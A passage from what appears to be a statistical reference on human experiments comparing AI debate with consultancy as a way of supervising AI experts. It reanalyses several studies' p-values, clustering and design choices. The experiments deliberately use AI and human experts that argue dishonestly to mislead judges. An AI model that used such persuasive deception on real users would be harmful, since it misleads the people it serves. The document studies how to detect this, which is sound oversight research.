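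Running conditions together also protects against unplanned changes. In the second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 106 freelancers each researched the same 48 questions online after seeing an AI's answer, and half also received AI-written suggestions about what to look up. The team recruited in two waves. It thought the first wave's instructions and incentives were deficient, so it changed both for the second wave, offering $15 per correct answer.

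| | With suggestions | Without suggestions | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wave 1 (67 people) | 72% | 74% | 0.027 |
| Wave 2 (39 people) | 75% | 74% | 0.54 |
| Both | 73% | 74% | 0.19 |

Accuracy with suggestions changed by 3 points between waves, more than the overall difference between the groups. The comparison remained fair because the team randomized people within each wave. If each group had worked in its own wave, nobody could have separated the effect of the suggestions from the effect of the pay. The effect of the suggestions may not have changed between waves, since a direct test for a change isn't significant on any of the three primary measures (assuming equal groups within each wave).

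### Researchers as judges, and pilot data

Researchers are convenient judges, but they know the hypothesis, and judges can always tell whether a session is a debate or a consultancy. A researcher who hopes debate will work may unknowingly read debates more patiently. If 5 of 15 judges are researchers and this bias raises their gap between debate and consultancy by 15 points, the study's average gap rises by 5. Ideally, nobody on the team should judge. If that is impossible, the plan should make the analysis that excludes researchers the primary one, and researchers who judge should not see interim results.

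A pilot can show that a design doesn't work before a team spends its budget. *NYU Code Debates Update Postmortem* describes a project in which people who couldn't program judged AI arguments about the output of code. The team ran two pilots with human judges and dropped the project in that form.

The main analysis should exclude pilot verdicts. Suppose a team goes ahead only if debate does better in its pilot, then counts the pilot as a fifth of the final sample. If the protocols are equally accurate, the chance of a significant result in favour of debate rises from 2.5% to about 4.4%. Pilot judges shouldn't take part in the main study either. Recchia and colleagues barred the 20 people in their pilot from the first experiment. A team can drop confusing questions after a pilot, but it should choose them without looking at which questions debate did better on.

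### Stopping when the result looks good

Sessions arrive over months, and checking the results along the way and stopping once p falls below 0.05 raises the risk of a false positive, because each check is another chance to cross the threshold by luck. For example, if both protocols have a true accuracy of 75%, verdicts are independent, and the team tests after every 80 verdicts up to 400, it has five chances to find a difference that doesn't exist.

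| Verdicts so far | Gap needed for p < 0.05 | Chance of a false positive by now | O'Brien–Fleming threshold for p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 19 points | 5% | 0.000005 |
| 160 | 13 points | 8% | 0.0013 |
| 240 | 11 points | 11% | 0.008 |
| 320 | 9.5 points | 13% | 0.023 |
| 400 | 8.5 points | 14% | 0.041 |

Testing the results five times as verdicts come in nearly triples the rate of false positives. Testing 20 times, once after every 20 verdicts, would raise the rate to about 25%. Stopping early also exaggerates the measured gap, because a team that stops at 80 verdicts must have observed a gap of at least 19 points.

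The simplest remedy is to fix the sample size and calculate no results by protocol until data collection ends. A team that may need to stop early can use group-sequential boundaries, which set a stricter threshold for each look so that the total chance of a false positive stays at 5%. The O'Brien–Fleming boundaries in the last column make early stopping very hard and leave the final test almost unchanged. For 80% power, they require a maximum sample about 3% larger than a study with one test. Pocock's boundaries use the same threshold at every look (0.016 for five looks), which makes early stopping easier but raises the maximum sample by about 23%.

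With a panel of 30 judges, the team could run one interim analysis after 15 have finished, using p-value thresholds of 0.005 then and 0.048 at the end. These thresholds rely on normal approximations, which work badly with few judges, so the team should check the false-positive rate by simulation, using its planned model.

Another option is to set a precision target, such as a standard error of 3.5 points for the gap, and collect verdicts until the study reaches it. This rule doesn't depend on whether debate is ahead. But the estimated standard error is noisy with few judges, and a team that checks it constantly will tend to stop when the estimate is below the true value. This problem stays small if the team schedules only a few checks, has someone run them who reports only the standard error, and sets a maximum sample size.

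### A specimen registration

Here is a short plan for an invented study with 30 judges and 90 questions. Under its assumptions, the standard error is about 3.4 points.

> 1. **Question and outcome.** Do judges choose the correct answer more often after debate than after consultancy? Our primary outcome is the final choice between two answers, scored right or wrong.
> 2. **Smallest gap of interest.** The smallest gap of interest is 10 percentage points. We will say that debate's advantage is smaller than this only if the whole 95% interval lies below 10.
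> 3. **Sample.** Each of 30 judges decides 36 questions, which gives 1,080 verdicts. The 90 questions come from 90 different stories, and each receives 12 verdicts. We assume accuracies of 75% and 85%, and standard deviations in debate's benefit of 10 points between judges and 15 between questions. Power is then about 80%, or 63% if those standard deviations are 15 and 20.
> 4. **Assignment.** Each judge sees 18 debates and 18 consultancies, and each question appears six times under each protocol. Consultants argue for the true answer half the time, for every judge and every question. The attached script assigns sessions in blocks of four, with two sessions per protocol in random order.
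> 5. **Experts.** One AI model writes a new transcript for every verdict. We attach its version number and our prompts.
> 6. **Judges.** No member of our team judges. Judges don't discuss sessions with each other, and they learn the correct answers after their last session. We exclude everyone who took part in our pilot, and all pilot data.
> 7. **Model.** We fit the logistic model `correct ~ protocol + (1 + protocol | judge) + (1 + protocol | question)` and calculate the p-value from 2,000 parametric bootstrap samples. We report the average gap in percentage points.
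> 8. **Fallback.** If the model doesn't converge, we remove the correlations between intercepts and slopes. If it still fails, we fit a linear model with the same slopes and a Kenward–Roger correction. We never remove the slopes. If a slope variance is zero, we repeat the bootstrap with a standard deviation of 0.6 in log-odds and use the larger p-value.
> 9. **Family of tests.** We have one primary test, at the 5% level. Two secondary tests compare debate with consultancies for the true answer and with consultancies for the false answer, using Holm's procedure. We label everything else exploratory.
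> 10. **Exclusions and missing sessions.** We drop a session only if the software fails before the verdict, or if the judge recognises the story before reading the transcript. If a judge leaves, we keep the verdicts already given, and a new judge takes over the remaining sessions. We also report the result with every missing debate scored wrong and every missing consultancy scored right.
> 11. **Stopping.** We stop at 1,080 verdicts or on 30 June, whichever comes first. Nobody calculates accuracy by protocol before then.

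### What registration changes in practice

*Preregistration in practice* summarises three comparisons of psychology papers. Schäfer and Schwarz found positive results in 64% of preregistered publications and 79% of others. The median effect size was 0.16 in the preregistered publications and 0.36 in the others. If the true effect is closer to 0.16, a team that plans for 0.36 needs about five times the sample it expects. Toth and colleagues found positive results in 48% of preregistered studies and 66% of others. The preregistered studies also gave a reason for their sample size more often (72% against 29%), but studies that gave a reason did not tend to have larger samples.

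The contrast is sharpest for registered reports. Scheel and colleagues found positive results in 44% of them, compared with 96% of ordinary papers. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* gives matching figures, apparently from the same comparison, for 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary articles.

None of these studies randomly assigned teams to preregister. Careful teams may register more often, and some teams may choose the format for ideas they expect to fail. *Registered reports* avoids part of this problem by comparing papers on extrasensory perception and psychokinesis, where most scientists expect no true effects. In 25 registered papers, 8.4% of tests were significant (95% interval 4.0% to 16.8%), compared with 28.4% in 35 unregistered papers. Only the registered figure is compatible with the 5% expected by chance.

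Registered reports allow unplanned analyses as long as the paper labels them, although critics often object that registration discourages exploration. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 standard papers. They rated the registered reports much higher for rigour and found no difference in novelty or creativity. Delay is a more practical problem for debate research, since AI debaters can become outdated while reviewers consider the plan.

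More serious objections are that plans can be vague and deviations can go unreported. A registration that allows several analyses does not constrain the researchers, and readers seldom compare a paper with its plan. Human studies of AI oversight include examples of both good and bad practice.

### Registered human studies of AI oversight

At least three human experiments in this field were preregistered: both of those by Recchia and colleagues and one in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026). Other experiments may also have been preregistered, even if their papers don't mention it.

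The registration for the 2026 study excluded participants who failed a comprehension or attention check, but didn't specify either check. The paper lists several later changes that readers wouldn't otherwise know about. The researchers excluded anyone who read faster than 400 words per minute, split one hypothesis into two, and left out another about whether humans and AI judges differ, even though they had the data. They also replaced odds ratios with percentage points, which makes the results easier to read and does little harm. The exclusions matter more, and readers need to see the results with and without the reading-speed limit.

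Recchia and colleagues also list their deviations, including an unplanned change in incentives and an error in the registered model for their first experiment. That experiment is closer to a debate study than their second. All participants questioned an AI model, and half first read its arguments for both answers, much like a one-turn debate. The registered tests found no overall benefit from the arguments, but an exploratory analysis found that they improved accuracy when the AI's own answer was wrong (p < 0.001). Each participant had only one such question, so repeated verdicts from the same judge can't explain the small p-value. This effect is a good candidate for the primary test of a new study.

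In the second experiment, two analyses disagreed about whether the groups differed significantly, and the plan determined which one took priority. The log-odds that participants gave the correct answer rose by 0.17 less in the group with suggestions. The registered primary analysis, a t-test with one number per participant, gave p = 0.09. The secondary mixed-effects model estimated nearly the same difference, 0.16, but with p = 0.010. That model had no random slope for each participant's change over time, so its standard error was only 0.060, whereas the spread between participants implies about 0.094. Because Recchia and colleagues had named the t-test as primary, their main conclusion was that the groups did not differ significantly.

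## Re-examining the 2023 result: 84% accuracy with debate, 74% with consultancy

Naming the main test in advance matters most when the p-value is close to 0.05. In the 2023 study by Michael and colleagues, the p-value was 0.04 for the difference between 84% accuracy with human debate and 74% with human consultancy. This difference is significant by the test they chose, but very small changes to the data or the test make it non-significant.

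### Who took part and what they found

The 19 participants were all New York University employees. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student with six years' experience of Jewish legal argument.

The questions came from the hard subset of QuALITY. Most people who had only 45 seconds with the story got them wrong, while everyone with unlimited time got them right. The team restricted its results to questions that needed more than a sentence or two of context.

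Judges received hourly pay regardless of their accuracy, but a leaderboard ranked them by a score. The score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they assigned to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each time they continued the session. A judge who answered 50% and stopped at once would score −1, which is better than the average of −1.24 in human consultancies but worse than the average of −0.89 in human debates.

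In two further conditions, GPT-4 replaced the human experts and people still judged.

| Condition | Sessions | Correct verdicts (reconstructed) | Accuracy | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 130 | 84% | 2.7 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 71 | 74% | 4.0 |
| AI debate | 87 | 68 | 78% | 3.8 |
| AI consultancy | 76 | 61 | 80% | 4.2 |

The paper gives percentages, not counts. Each percentage fits only one whole number, except the 84% for human debate, which fits both 129 and 130. The error analysis shows that 130 is right, because its percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 24 wrong verdicts for debates and out of 25 for consultancies. Judges therefore gave 130 correct verdicts in debates and 71 in consultancies (own arithmetic, like all later figures in this section without a named source).

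### How close the test was

A proportion test assumes that both protocols have the same true accuracy and estimates it from all the verdicts together. Here that is 201 out of 250, or 80.4%, so

SE = √[0.804 × 0.196 × (1/154 + 1/96)] ≈ 0.052

The 10.5-point gap is 2.03 standard errors from zero, which gives p = 0.043 and matches the published value. This table shows the p-value under other reasonable calculations and after small changes to the data.

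| Calculation | p |
|---|---|
| Proportion test, as published | 0.043 |
| Separate variances for the two protocols | 0.051 |
| With a continuity correction | 0.063 |
| One correct debate verdict changed to wrong | 0.059 |
| One wrong consultancy verdict changed to correct | 0.066 |
| With a design effect of 1.07 | 0.050 |
| With a design effect of 1.25 | 0.070 |
| With a design effect of 1.5 | 0.098 |

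The second row uses the standard error formula from the start of this reference. The continuity correction accounts for verdicts being whole-number counts, and some software applies it by default. A design effect of 1.07 is smaller than nearly all the values in earlier sections.

The appendix lists 155 human debates, one more than the main results. Including the extra debate gives p = 0.040 if its judge was right and p = 0.056 if the judge was wrong, so this one verdict could determine whether the result is significant at the 0.05 level.

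None of this shows that debate doesn't help. A p-value of 0.06 is nearly as much evidence as one of 0.04, so it would be silly to accept the result at one and dismiss it at the other. The 95% interval for the gap runs from 0 to 21 points, give or take a point, under any of the first three calculations. A true gap of 10 points makes the observed gap seven or eight times as likely as no gap would, but less than twice as likely as a true gap of 5 points would. The study therefore gives some support to debate but very little information about how much it helps.

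Its power was also low. If the true accuracies were 84% and 74%, a study with 154 debates and 96 consultancies would have about 46% power, even with independent verdicts (49% with the pooled test above). A design effect of 1.5 would reduce that to about 33%. Splitting the 250 sessions equally would have raised power only to 50%. For 80% power, the team would have needed about 565 human sessions in the same proportions. An observed gap below 10.1 points would not have been significant. The next section considers how much significant estimates from such small studies exaggerate the true effect.

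### Do verdicts on the same story agree?

Michael and colleagues knew that the judges' verdicts weren't independent and made two checks. The first compared the variance of all verdicts in a condition with the average variance among verdicts on the same story or question. If some stories were much easier than others, verdicts on the same story would vary less.

| Condition | Variance overall | Within stories | Within questions | Sessions per story | Sessions per question |
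|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 2.87 | 1.45 |
| Human consultancy | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 1.88 | 1.57 |
| AI debate | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 1.89 | 1.16 |
| AI consultancy | 0.16 | 0.21 | – | 1.58 | 1.0 |

Only one figure falls below the overall variance, and the gap is small. The team found no clear evidence that the choice of story or question strongly determines the outcome.

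That wording is fair, but the p-value doesn't need a strong effect to cross 0.05. If debates and consultancies used different stories, an intraclass correlation of about 0.05 within stories would produce the design effect of 1.07. It would lower the expected variance within stories from 0.13 to about 0.125, which is hard to see in a table with two decimal places. (The overall variance for human consultancy should in fact be 0.19 if judges got 71 of 96 right, so the one apparent sign of clustering may come from slightly different data.)

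These averages are also noisy. The 155 debates covered about 107 questions, so at most 48 questions had more than one debate. Two verdicts on a question either agree, giving a variance of 0, or disagree, giving 0.5. With 48 such pairs, chance would typically move the estimated correlation by about 0.2 in either direction. For stories with two consultancies each, the typical error is about 0.15. The check could have detected very strong clustering, but it can't distinguish a correlation of 0.05 from zero.

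Having only two or three verdicts per story also limits how much clustering can increase the variance. Even an intraclass correlation of 0.2 would multiply it by only about 1.25 (the design effect). Clustering by story and question could easily make the result statistically non-significant, but it is unlikely to have made a useless protocol look 10 points better.

### The model with judge effects

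The second check was a logistic mixed-effects model of all four conditions, with random intercepts and slopes for judges. The coefficient for human consultancy relative to human debate was −0.7 in log-odds (p = 0.0487).

The intercept of 1.8 corresponds to 86% accuracy for a typical judge in a human debate. In a human consultancy, the log-odds fall by 0.7 to 1.1, which corresponds to 75% accuracy and about half the odds of a correct verdict. Averaging over the estimated variation between judges gives about 85% and 73%, close to the raw percentages. The difference therefore doesn't seem to come from better judges having done more of the debates.

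The uncertainty is as large as before. If the typical judge's accuracy in debate is 86%, the 95% interval for the coefficient puts accuracy in consultancy between about 60% and just under 86%.

The model leaves out questions, stories, debaters and dates. Including any of these could increase the standard error, and an increase of only 0.6% would push the p-value above 0.05. If the p-value comes from a Wald test, it also doesn't account for the small number of judges. Using a t-distribution with 18 degrees of freedom would raise it to about 0.06.

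In the model, the benefit of debate over consultancy varies between judges with an estimated variance of 0.3 in log-odds, which is a standard deviation of roughly 10 percentage points at 75% accuracy. Many of the invented studies in earlier sections assume the same value, but an estimate from at most 19 judges could be far off. For AI consultancy the variance is 2.8. Taken literally, a judge one standard deviation below average would be right about 52% of the time, and one a standard deviation above average about 97%.

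One possible reason is that some judges had learned to recognise when GPT-4 was arguing for the wrong answer. In the project's feedback sessions, participants shared tricks such as asking the model to summarise the whole story, since it often revealed the correct answer when arguing for the wrong one.

### Debates came first

Data collection began in February 2023, but the team did not develop the consultancy baseline until June. All the human consultancies therefore come from the last months of the project, while the debates span the whole period. Participants changed between spring and summer, and some worked much faster than others.

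This could bias the comparison in either direction. By June, judges had read many debates and knew how experts twist quotations, which should have helped them in consultancies. But they had no practice at questioning a lone expert. When regular feedback sessions started, participants already had experience with human debates but were still learning to judge consultancies. The experts were learning too, and one piece of advice for dishonest consultants was to claim that the story contained no evidence for the other answer.

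Neither of the team's checks accounts for when judgments were made. The mixed-effects model adjusts for a judge's identity, but it treats that judge as equally skilled in February and August. A bias of 0.4 percentage points in favour of debate would be enough to explain why the result was significant, and practice can easily change accuracy by more than that. The simplest check is to compare consultancies only with debates from June onwards, though this makes the sample smaller.

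The team doesn't report a target sample size, saying only that it tried to collect as much data as engineering, participants' time and its own foresight allowed. Those are ordinary reasons to stop, but researchers who judge sessions and see the correct answers also learn roughly which protocol is ahead. If that knowledge influenced when they stopped, even slightly, the p-value is too low.

### Researchers among the judges

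Six of the 19 participants were researchers who knew what the study was meant to test. The team hid participants' identities from each other until after the feedback form. That reduces favouritism towards particular debaters, but a researcher could still try harder in a debate.

The two judges with perfect records decided 36 human debates between them, almost a quarter of the total, and one author has said that both were co-authors of the paper. Without those 36 verdicts, accuracy in human debate falls to 80% (94 out of 118), and the gap with consultancy shrinks to 6 points (p = 0.32).

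That calculation is too harsh on debate. It removes two judges' debates because those judges did well, which lowers the average whether or not debate works, but it keeps their consultancies. A fair version would drop all six researchers from both protocols. Another author has said that the pair did comparatively worse in the other conditions. We would expect this if debate helps careful judges, but also if researchers who believed in debate put more effort into judging debates. We can't separate the two explanations using the published figures.

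### Six comparisons between four conditions

These are the results of a proportion test on each pair of conditions.

| Comparison | Gap | p |
|---|---|---|
| Human debate and human consultancy | 10.5 points | 0.04 |
| Human debate and AI debate | 6.3 points | 0.22 |
| AI consultancy and human consultancy | 6.3 points | 0.33 |
| Human debate and AI consultancy | 4.2 points | 0.43 |
| AI debate and human consultancy | 4.2 points | 0.51 |
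| AI consultancy and AI debate | 2.1 points | 0.74 |

If all six tests form one family, Holm's procedure raises the smallest p-value to 0.26. If the family includes only the two tests of debate against consultancy, one with human experts and one with AI experts, the procedure raises it to 0.09.

In reply to this criticism, Julian Michael, the lead author, has said that human debate against human consultancy was the primary comparison, and that the team expected a clear difference there because the two protocols should diverge as experts become more skilled. The team made no correction for multiple tests, and none is needed if that was the plan. I find the account plausible, since the paper presents the human experiments as its main results and the AI ones as an addition. But readers have to trust that this plan existed, and a detailed version of it can't predate the June baseline.

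The data are too few to establish the wider claim by Michael and colleagues that, with more skilled debaters, accuracy goes up in debate and down in consultancy. They base this claim on the change from AI to human experts, which raised accuracy in debate from 78% to 84% and lowered it in consultancy from 80% to 74%. Debate's supporters would predict this pattern, but neither change is significant, and a direct test of whether debate's advantage is larger with human experts than with AI experts gives p = 0.13.

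The AI conditions did not show that debate fails with weaker experts either. Consultancy was ahead by 2 points, with a 95% interval from about 10 points in favour of debate to 15 points in favour of consultancy. GPT-4 also argued badly. It quoted less than half as much per round as the human experts, and 35% of the quoted material in its debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% in human debates.

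### Evidence beyond the p-value

The strongest argument for the paper's conclusion comes from separating honest from dishonest consultancies. Dishonest human consultants deceived their judges 40% of the time. If half of the 96 consultancies were dishonest, they account for about 19 of the 25 wrong verdicts, and judges were right in about 88% of the honest ones. Judges' 84% accuracy with debate was therefore close to their accuracy with honest consultants and 24 points above their 60% accuracy with dishonest ones.

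The 24-point difference has a p-value below 0.001 and would stay significant with a design effect as high as 3. It is good evidence that people in this study were much harder to mislead when a second expert could object. Carro and colleagues later found a similar pattern with different judges and questions. On its own, the difference isn't a fair test of accuracy, because judges who trust every consultant would always be wrong when the consultant lies and always be right when the consultant tells the truth.

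The error analysis suggests that hidden evidence could account for the whole gap. In 13 of the 25 consultancies judged incorrectly, the judge couldn't get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. If those 13 judgments had been correct, consultancy accuracy would have been 88%, higher than the 84% for debate. Judges can also miss evidence in debates, and in 11 of the 24 debates judged incorrectly, the honest debater failed to use important evidence well. That is 7% of all human debates, compared with hidden evidence in 14% of human consultancies.

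The authors argue that debate's errors would be easier to fix than consultancy's. Judges ended a third of the debates they got wrong too early, either after a single round or straight after changing their minds, and a rule requiring another round would prevent this. The authors also estimate that faulty questions limit accuracy to about 92.5%, which puts debate 8.5 points below that limit. These arguments are reasonable, and the team read every transcript, but it assigned the error categories itself, knowing the protocol and the outcome, and examined only the sessions that went wrong. One of the categories, failing to extract evidence from a dishonest consultant, can't apply to a debate.

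Debates also took fewer rounds than consultancies (p < 0.0001), and this difference would remain significant unless the design effect reached about 6. The paper's headline figure, that debates were 68% as long as consultancies, measures length in rounds. Debaters wrote more per round, so debates were about 89% as long in characters.

In two earlier experiments from the same research group, Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that neither one-turn nor two-turn debates significantly improved accuracy on QuALITY questions. Michael and colleagues offer several explanations: those judges could skim the story for 90 seconds, couldn't question the debaters, and saw debates that ended after at most one rebuttal. The null results show that the group was willing to publish disappointing findings, but they also mean that the significant 2023 result came from a third version of the experiment, which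 should make us a little more cautious about it.

Michael has said that he wished the team had more data for the main comparison. He has estimated that each human debate took about two person-hours. At that rate, the extra sessions needed for 80% power would have taken roughly 600 person-hours, before any allowance for clustering.

More data of the same kind would not have removed the other limitations listed in the paper. The judges began with no strong opinions, and the experts' only advantage over them was access to the story. Stronger dishonest debaters might also find tactics that the students missed. If so, some of debate's 84% accuracy came from mistakes by the dishonest side.

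### What the released data could settle

Later work often repeats the result without its uncertainty. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* says debate did "significantly better than consultancy", with the caveat that the study covered only one domain. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites the study among experiments in which judges were less accurate under consultancy. Both descriptions are accurate, but they omit that the difference would not have been statistically significant if one verdict had been different.

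*Data for "Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts"* (Michael, Rein and Bowman, 2023) is a public 19-megabyte archive available through New York University. Its release date is listed in the university's catalogue as 30 September 2024. Other researchers have used the transcripts to train AI debaters and consultants. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) took speeches from 97 of the debates and 98 rounds of consultancy.

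Nobody appears to have published a reanalysis with crossed effects for judges and questions. One would need the judge, question, story, experts and date of every session. The team must have had most of these, since it fitted judge effects and calculated variances by story and question. If the archive includes them, a reanalysis could add question and story effects to the existing model, give debaters separate effects for honest and dishonest roles, and repeat the comparison without researchers or without debates held before June.

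With 250 human sessions, the interval would still be about 20 points wide. The most useful result would be the size of the gap under each restriction. A gap that stayed near 10 points among non-researchers judging from June onwards would considerably reduce the main doubts about bias, even if the p-value were well above 0.05.

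## How far the other human results could be noise

The gap between human debate and human consultancy in 2023 had a standard error of about 5.4 points, so only a measured gap above roughly 10.5 points could be significant. If the true gap was 5 points, the result for debate could be significant only if chance made the measured gap at least twice as large as the true one.

### Errors of sign and size

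In 2014, Andrew Gelman and John Carlin named two consequences of this. A significant estimate can exaggerate the true effect (a type M error, for magnitude) or point in the wrong direction (a type S error, for sign). To see how likely each error is, an analyst assumes a true gap, imagines repeating the study many times, and looks only at the repeats with significant results. This table shows the results for a standard error of 5.4 points (own arithmetic, like all later figures in this section without a named source).

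| True gap | Power | Average size of significant estimates | Exaggeration | Share with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 7% | 13 points | 6.4 times | 15% |
| 5 points | 15% | 13 points | 2.7 times | 1% |
| 10 points | 46% | 15 points | 1.5 times | Almost none |
| 15 points | 79% | 17 points | 1.1 times | Almost none |

The average significant estimate is nearly the same whether the true gap is 2 points or 10. A significant gap of 13 points in a study this size is therefore weak evidence of whether the true gap is small or large. The direction of the estimate is much more reliable than its size, unless the true gap is tiny.

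Gelman and Carlin recommend taking the assumed gap from outside the study, because the study's own estimate may already be exaggerated.

Ignoring clustering makes both errors worse. If the true gap is 5 points and the analyst overlooks a design effect of 1.5, the share of significant results with the wrong sign rises from about 1% to 4%.

An imprecise study can also miss a real benefit, so null results need the same scrutiny as significant ones.

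### Two null results from 2022

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, recruited 194 crowd workers to choose between two answers to questions about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories. Workers had 90 seconds with the text, far too little to read it. They saw only the text in the first condition. The second added short quotations that hired writers had picked to support each answer, and the third added both the quotations and a written argument for each answer. Workers rotated through the conditions in a counterbalanced order, and three workers judged each question.

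The released dataset contains arguments for 1,472 questions. If three workers judged each one in every condition, there were about 4,400 verdicts per condition, far more than in any other study here. The paper breaks accuracy down by how the team chose the wrong answer, and about half of the questions belong in the first row of that breakdown.

| Who found the wrong answer tempting | Text only | With quotations | With quotations and arguments |
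|---|---|---|---|
| Both hurried and careful readers | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Hurried readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Careful readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

Adding arguments to the quotations lowered accuracy in all three rows, by 2 to 3 points overall. If the verdicts were independent, the standard error would be about 1 point and the drop would be statistically significant. A design effect somewhere between 1.4 and 2.7 would remove that significance, so the harm is doubtful. Clustering is much less likely to be hiding a large benefit, because the design effect would have to be about 15 for the data to be compatible with arguments adding 5 points.

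Parrish and colleagues also provide rare evidence of how much judges differ. Among workers who completed at least ten tasks in every condition, the correlation between accuracy in one condition and accuracy in another ranged from 0.15 to 0.43. If each worker gave 15 to 40 verdicts per condition, a correlation of 0.3 implies that true accuracy varied between workers with a standard deviation of roughly 5 to 8 percentage points. The intraclass correlation would then be 0.01 to 0.03, lower than the 0.05 and 0.10 assumed in earlier sections. These workers had all passed a reading test, so a less selected group would probably vary more.

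The effect of the arguments probably varied too. Of 91 workers who answered a follow-up survey, 51 said they used the arguments and 21 said they ignored them, either from the start or after finding them too misleading.

This null result is strong but narrow. Quotations and arguments together raised accuracy by 2 to 4 points over the text alone, and the quotations account for all of that gain. In the later studies of hidden stories, both debate and consultancy include quotations. The 2022 experiment had no consultancy condition, so it can't contradict a finding that debate beats consultancy.

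Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues then added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). They started with 32 freelance judges and kept the 16 who did best in a pilot. Judges had up to five minutes per judgment and could abstain. At first, the bonuses made abstaining worthwhile for anyone less than 60% sure, but the team later raised that threshold to 75%.

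| After counter-arguments | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct, leaving out abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% threshold, quotations only | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 81.0% |
| 60% threshold, with arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 77.7% |
| 75% threshold, quotations only | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% | 83.0% |
| 75% threshold, with arguments | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 82.9% |

The estimated effect of the arguments is −3 points under the first threshold and zero under the second. An analysis of variance that accounted for repeated verdicts from the same judge found neither a significant effect of the arguments nor an interaction with the threshold.

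It is hard to say how large a benefit this study could have missed, because the paper reports neither the number of questions nor any intervals. The degrees of freedom in one test imply that it included 13 judges. If the benefit of arguments varied between judges with a standard deviation of 10 points, each estimate from 13 judges would have a margin of error of 6 points either way, even with unlimited questions. A true benefit of 5 points under the second threshold is therefore quite possible, but a benefit of 10 points is unlikely, provided the judges gave at least a few hundred verdicts per condition.

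The first study rules out a worthwhile benefit from one-turn arguments beyond what quotations provide, at least for hurried readers. The second found no benefit from two turns but does not rule one out.

### Twenty-one judges and 47 questions

The human experiment by Khan and colleagues is the most precise comparison of debate with consultancy so far. Its judges were wrong in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies. If the 953 verdicts were independent, the 10-point gap would have a standard error of 2.4 points and a 95% interval from 5 to 15 points.

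The experiment is well designed for comparing protocols. Each judge received all 47 questions, for a possible total of 987 verdicts. The team collected 97% of them, so it had little room to stop early when the results looked good. Judges saw each protocol about equally often during the same four weeks and received no feedback after training. The effects of judges' general skill, questions' general difficulty and practice should therefore mostly cancel when protocols are compared.

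The remaining source of noise is variation in how much debate helps across judges and questions. This reference assumes standard deviations of 10 points between judges and 15 between questions, which raise the standard error to 3.8 points. That is a design effect of about 2.5, and the combined result would stay significant up to a design effect of about 4.4. The p-value is 0.016 after allowing for there being only 21 judges. With standard deviations of 15 and 20 points, it would be about 0.06, so the result stays significant under plausible clustering but could lose significance if the clustering were stronger.

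There is some reason to expect judges to differ in accuracy. Khan and colleagues found that accuracy varied much more from judge to judge in consultancies with a dishonest consultant than in debates. They also chose at random, for each verdict, whether the consultant was honest or dishonest, so some judges met more dishonest consultants than others, which adds noise.

The paper tests the static and interactive versions of the comparison separately, with p-values of 0.001 for static and 0.048 for interactive. In static consultancies, GPT-4-Turbo has already questioned the consultant. The main text doesn't name the test or mention any adjustment for judges or questions. Ordinary tests on independent verdicts would give those p-values if the gaps were about 11.5 points for static and 6.5 points for interactive.

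| | Static | Interactive |
|---|---|---|
| Published p-value | 0.001 | 0.048 |
| Approximate gap | 11.5 points | 6.5 points |
| Design effect that would remove significance | 2.8 | 1.02 |
| p-value with the assumed variation between judges and questions | 0.01 | 0.14 |

The interactive result is as fragile as the one from 2023, and the static result is fairly robust. But the two gaps differ by about 5 points, with a standard error of nearly 5 even if the verdicts are independent, so the results don't show that debate helps more when judges can't ask questions.

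Before the main test, Khan and colleagues ran seven smaller rounds with human judges, using new questions each time. Six of them compared debate with consultancy, and debate came out ahead in all six. This supports the main test, since a lucky choice of questions can't easily explain that result. But the rounds aren't independent replications. They all drew their judges from the same pool, so a lucky choice of judges could still explain the result. The team was also adjusting prompts and models between rounds, and it didn't make the transcripts equally long until the sixth, when it started giving consultants twice as many words as each debater.

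The paper also reports that judges with no expert help were right 60% of the time, compared with 88% after debate. The 60% comes from a later experiment with 24 different questions and 480 verdicts. The 28-point difference is far too large for the different questions or the clustering to explain, but it shows only that debate beats guessing from the question.

None of these calculations uses the paper's language-model judges, who scored 76% after debate and 54% after consultancy.

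### The COVID-19 claims

The 10-point gap in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* is based on 448 sessions under each protocol. Half of the 68 judges held mainstream beliefs about the pandemic and half were sceptics.

If the sessions were independent, the standard error would be 3.2 points, the interval would run from 4 to 16 points, and p would be about 0.001. The result would lose significance at a design effect of about 2.6, which is unlikely with 13 verdicts per judge and about seven per claim. Under the assumptions used for Khan and colleagues, the design effect is about 1.25 and the p-value is 0.004.

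The way judges were chosen for the debates is a bigger weakness than clustering. According to the appendix, all 68 judges did consultancies first. The team then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised, and probably better, than the consultancy judges.

If judges' true accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 points and the team had kept exactly the most accurate 51, their average would be about 4 points above that of the full panel. Taking 4 points off the gap would raise the p-value to about 0.05, even if the sessions were independent. The real effect of selection was probably smaller, because good explanations are an imperfect guide to accuracy. Before getting any help, judges were right 63.2% of the time in the debate sessions and 61.4% in the consultancy sessions,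 a difference of under 2 points. But accuracy without help doesn't measure skill at questioning an AI model, which judges had been able to practise in the consultancies.

Comparing the 51 judges' debate results with their own consultancy results would remove the effect of selecting better judges, though not the effect of practice. The team has released its data, so somebody could do this now.

#### Mainstream believers and sceptics

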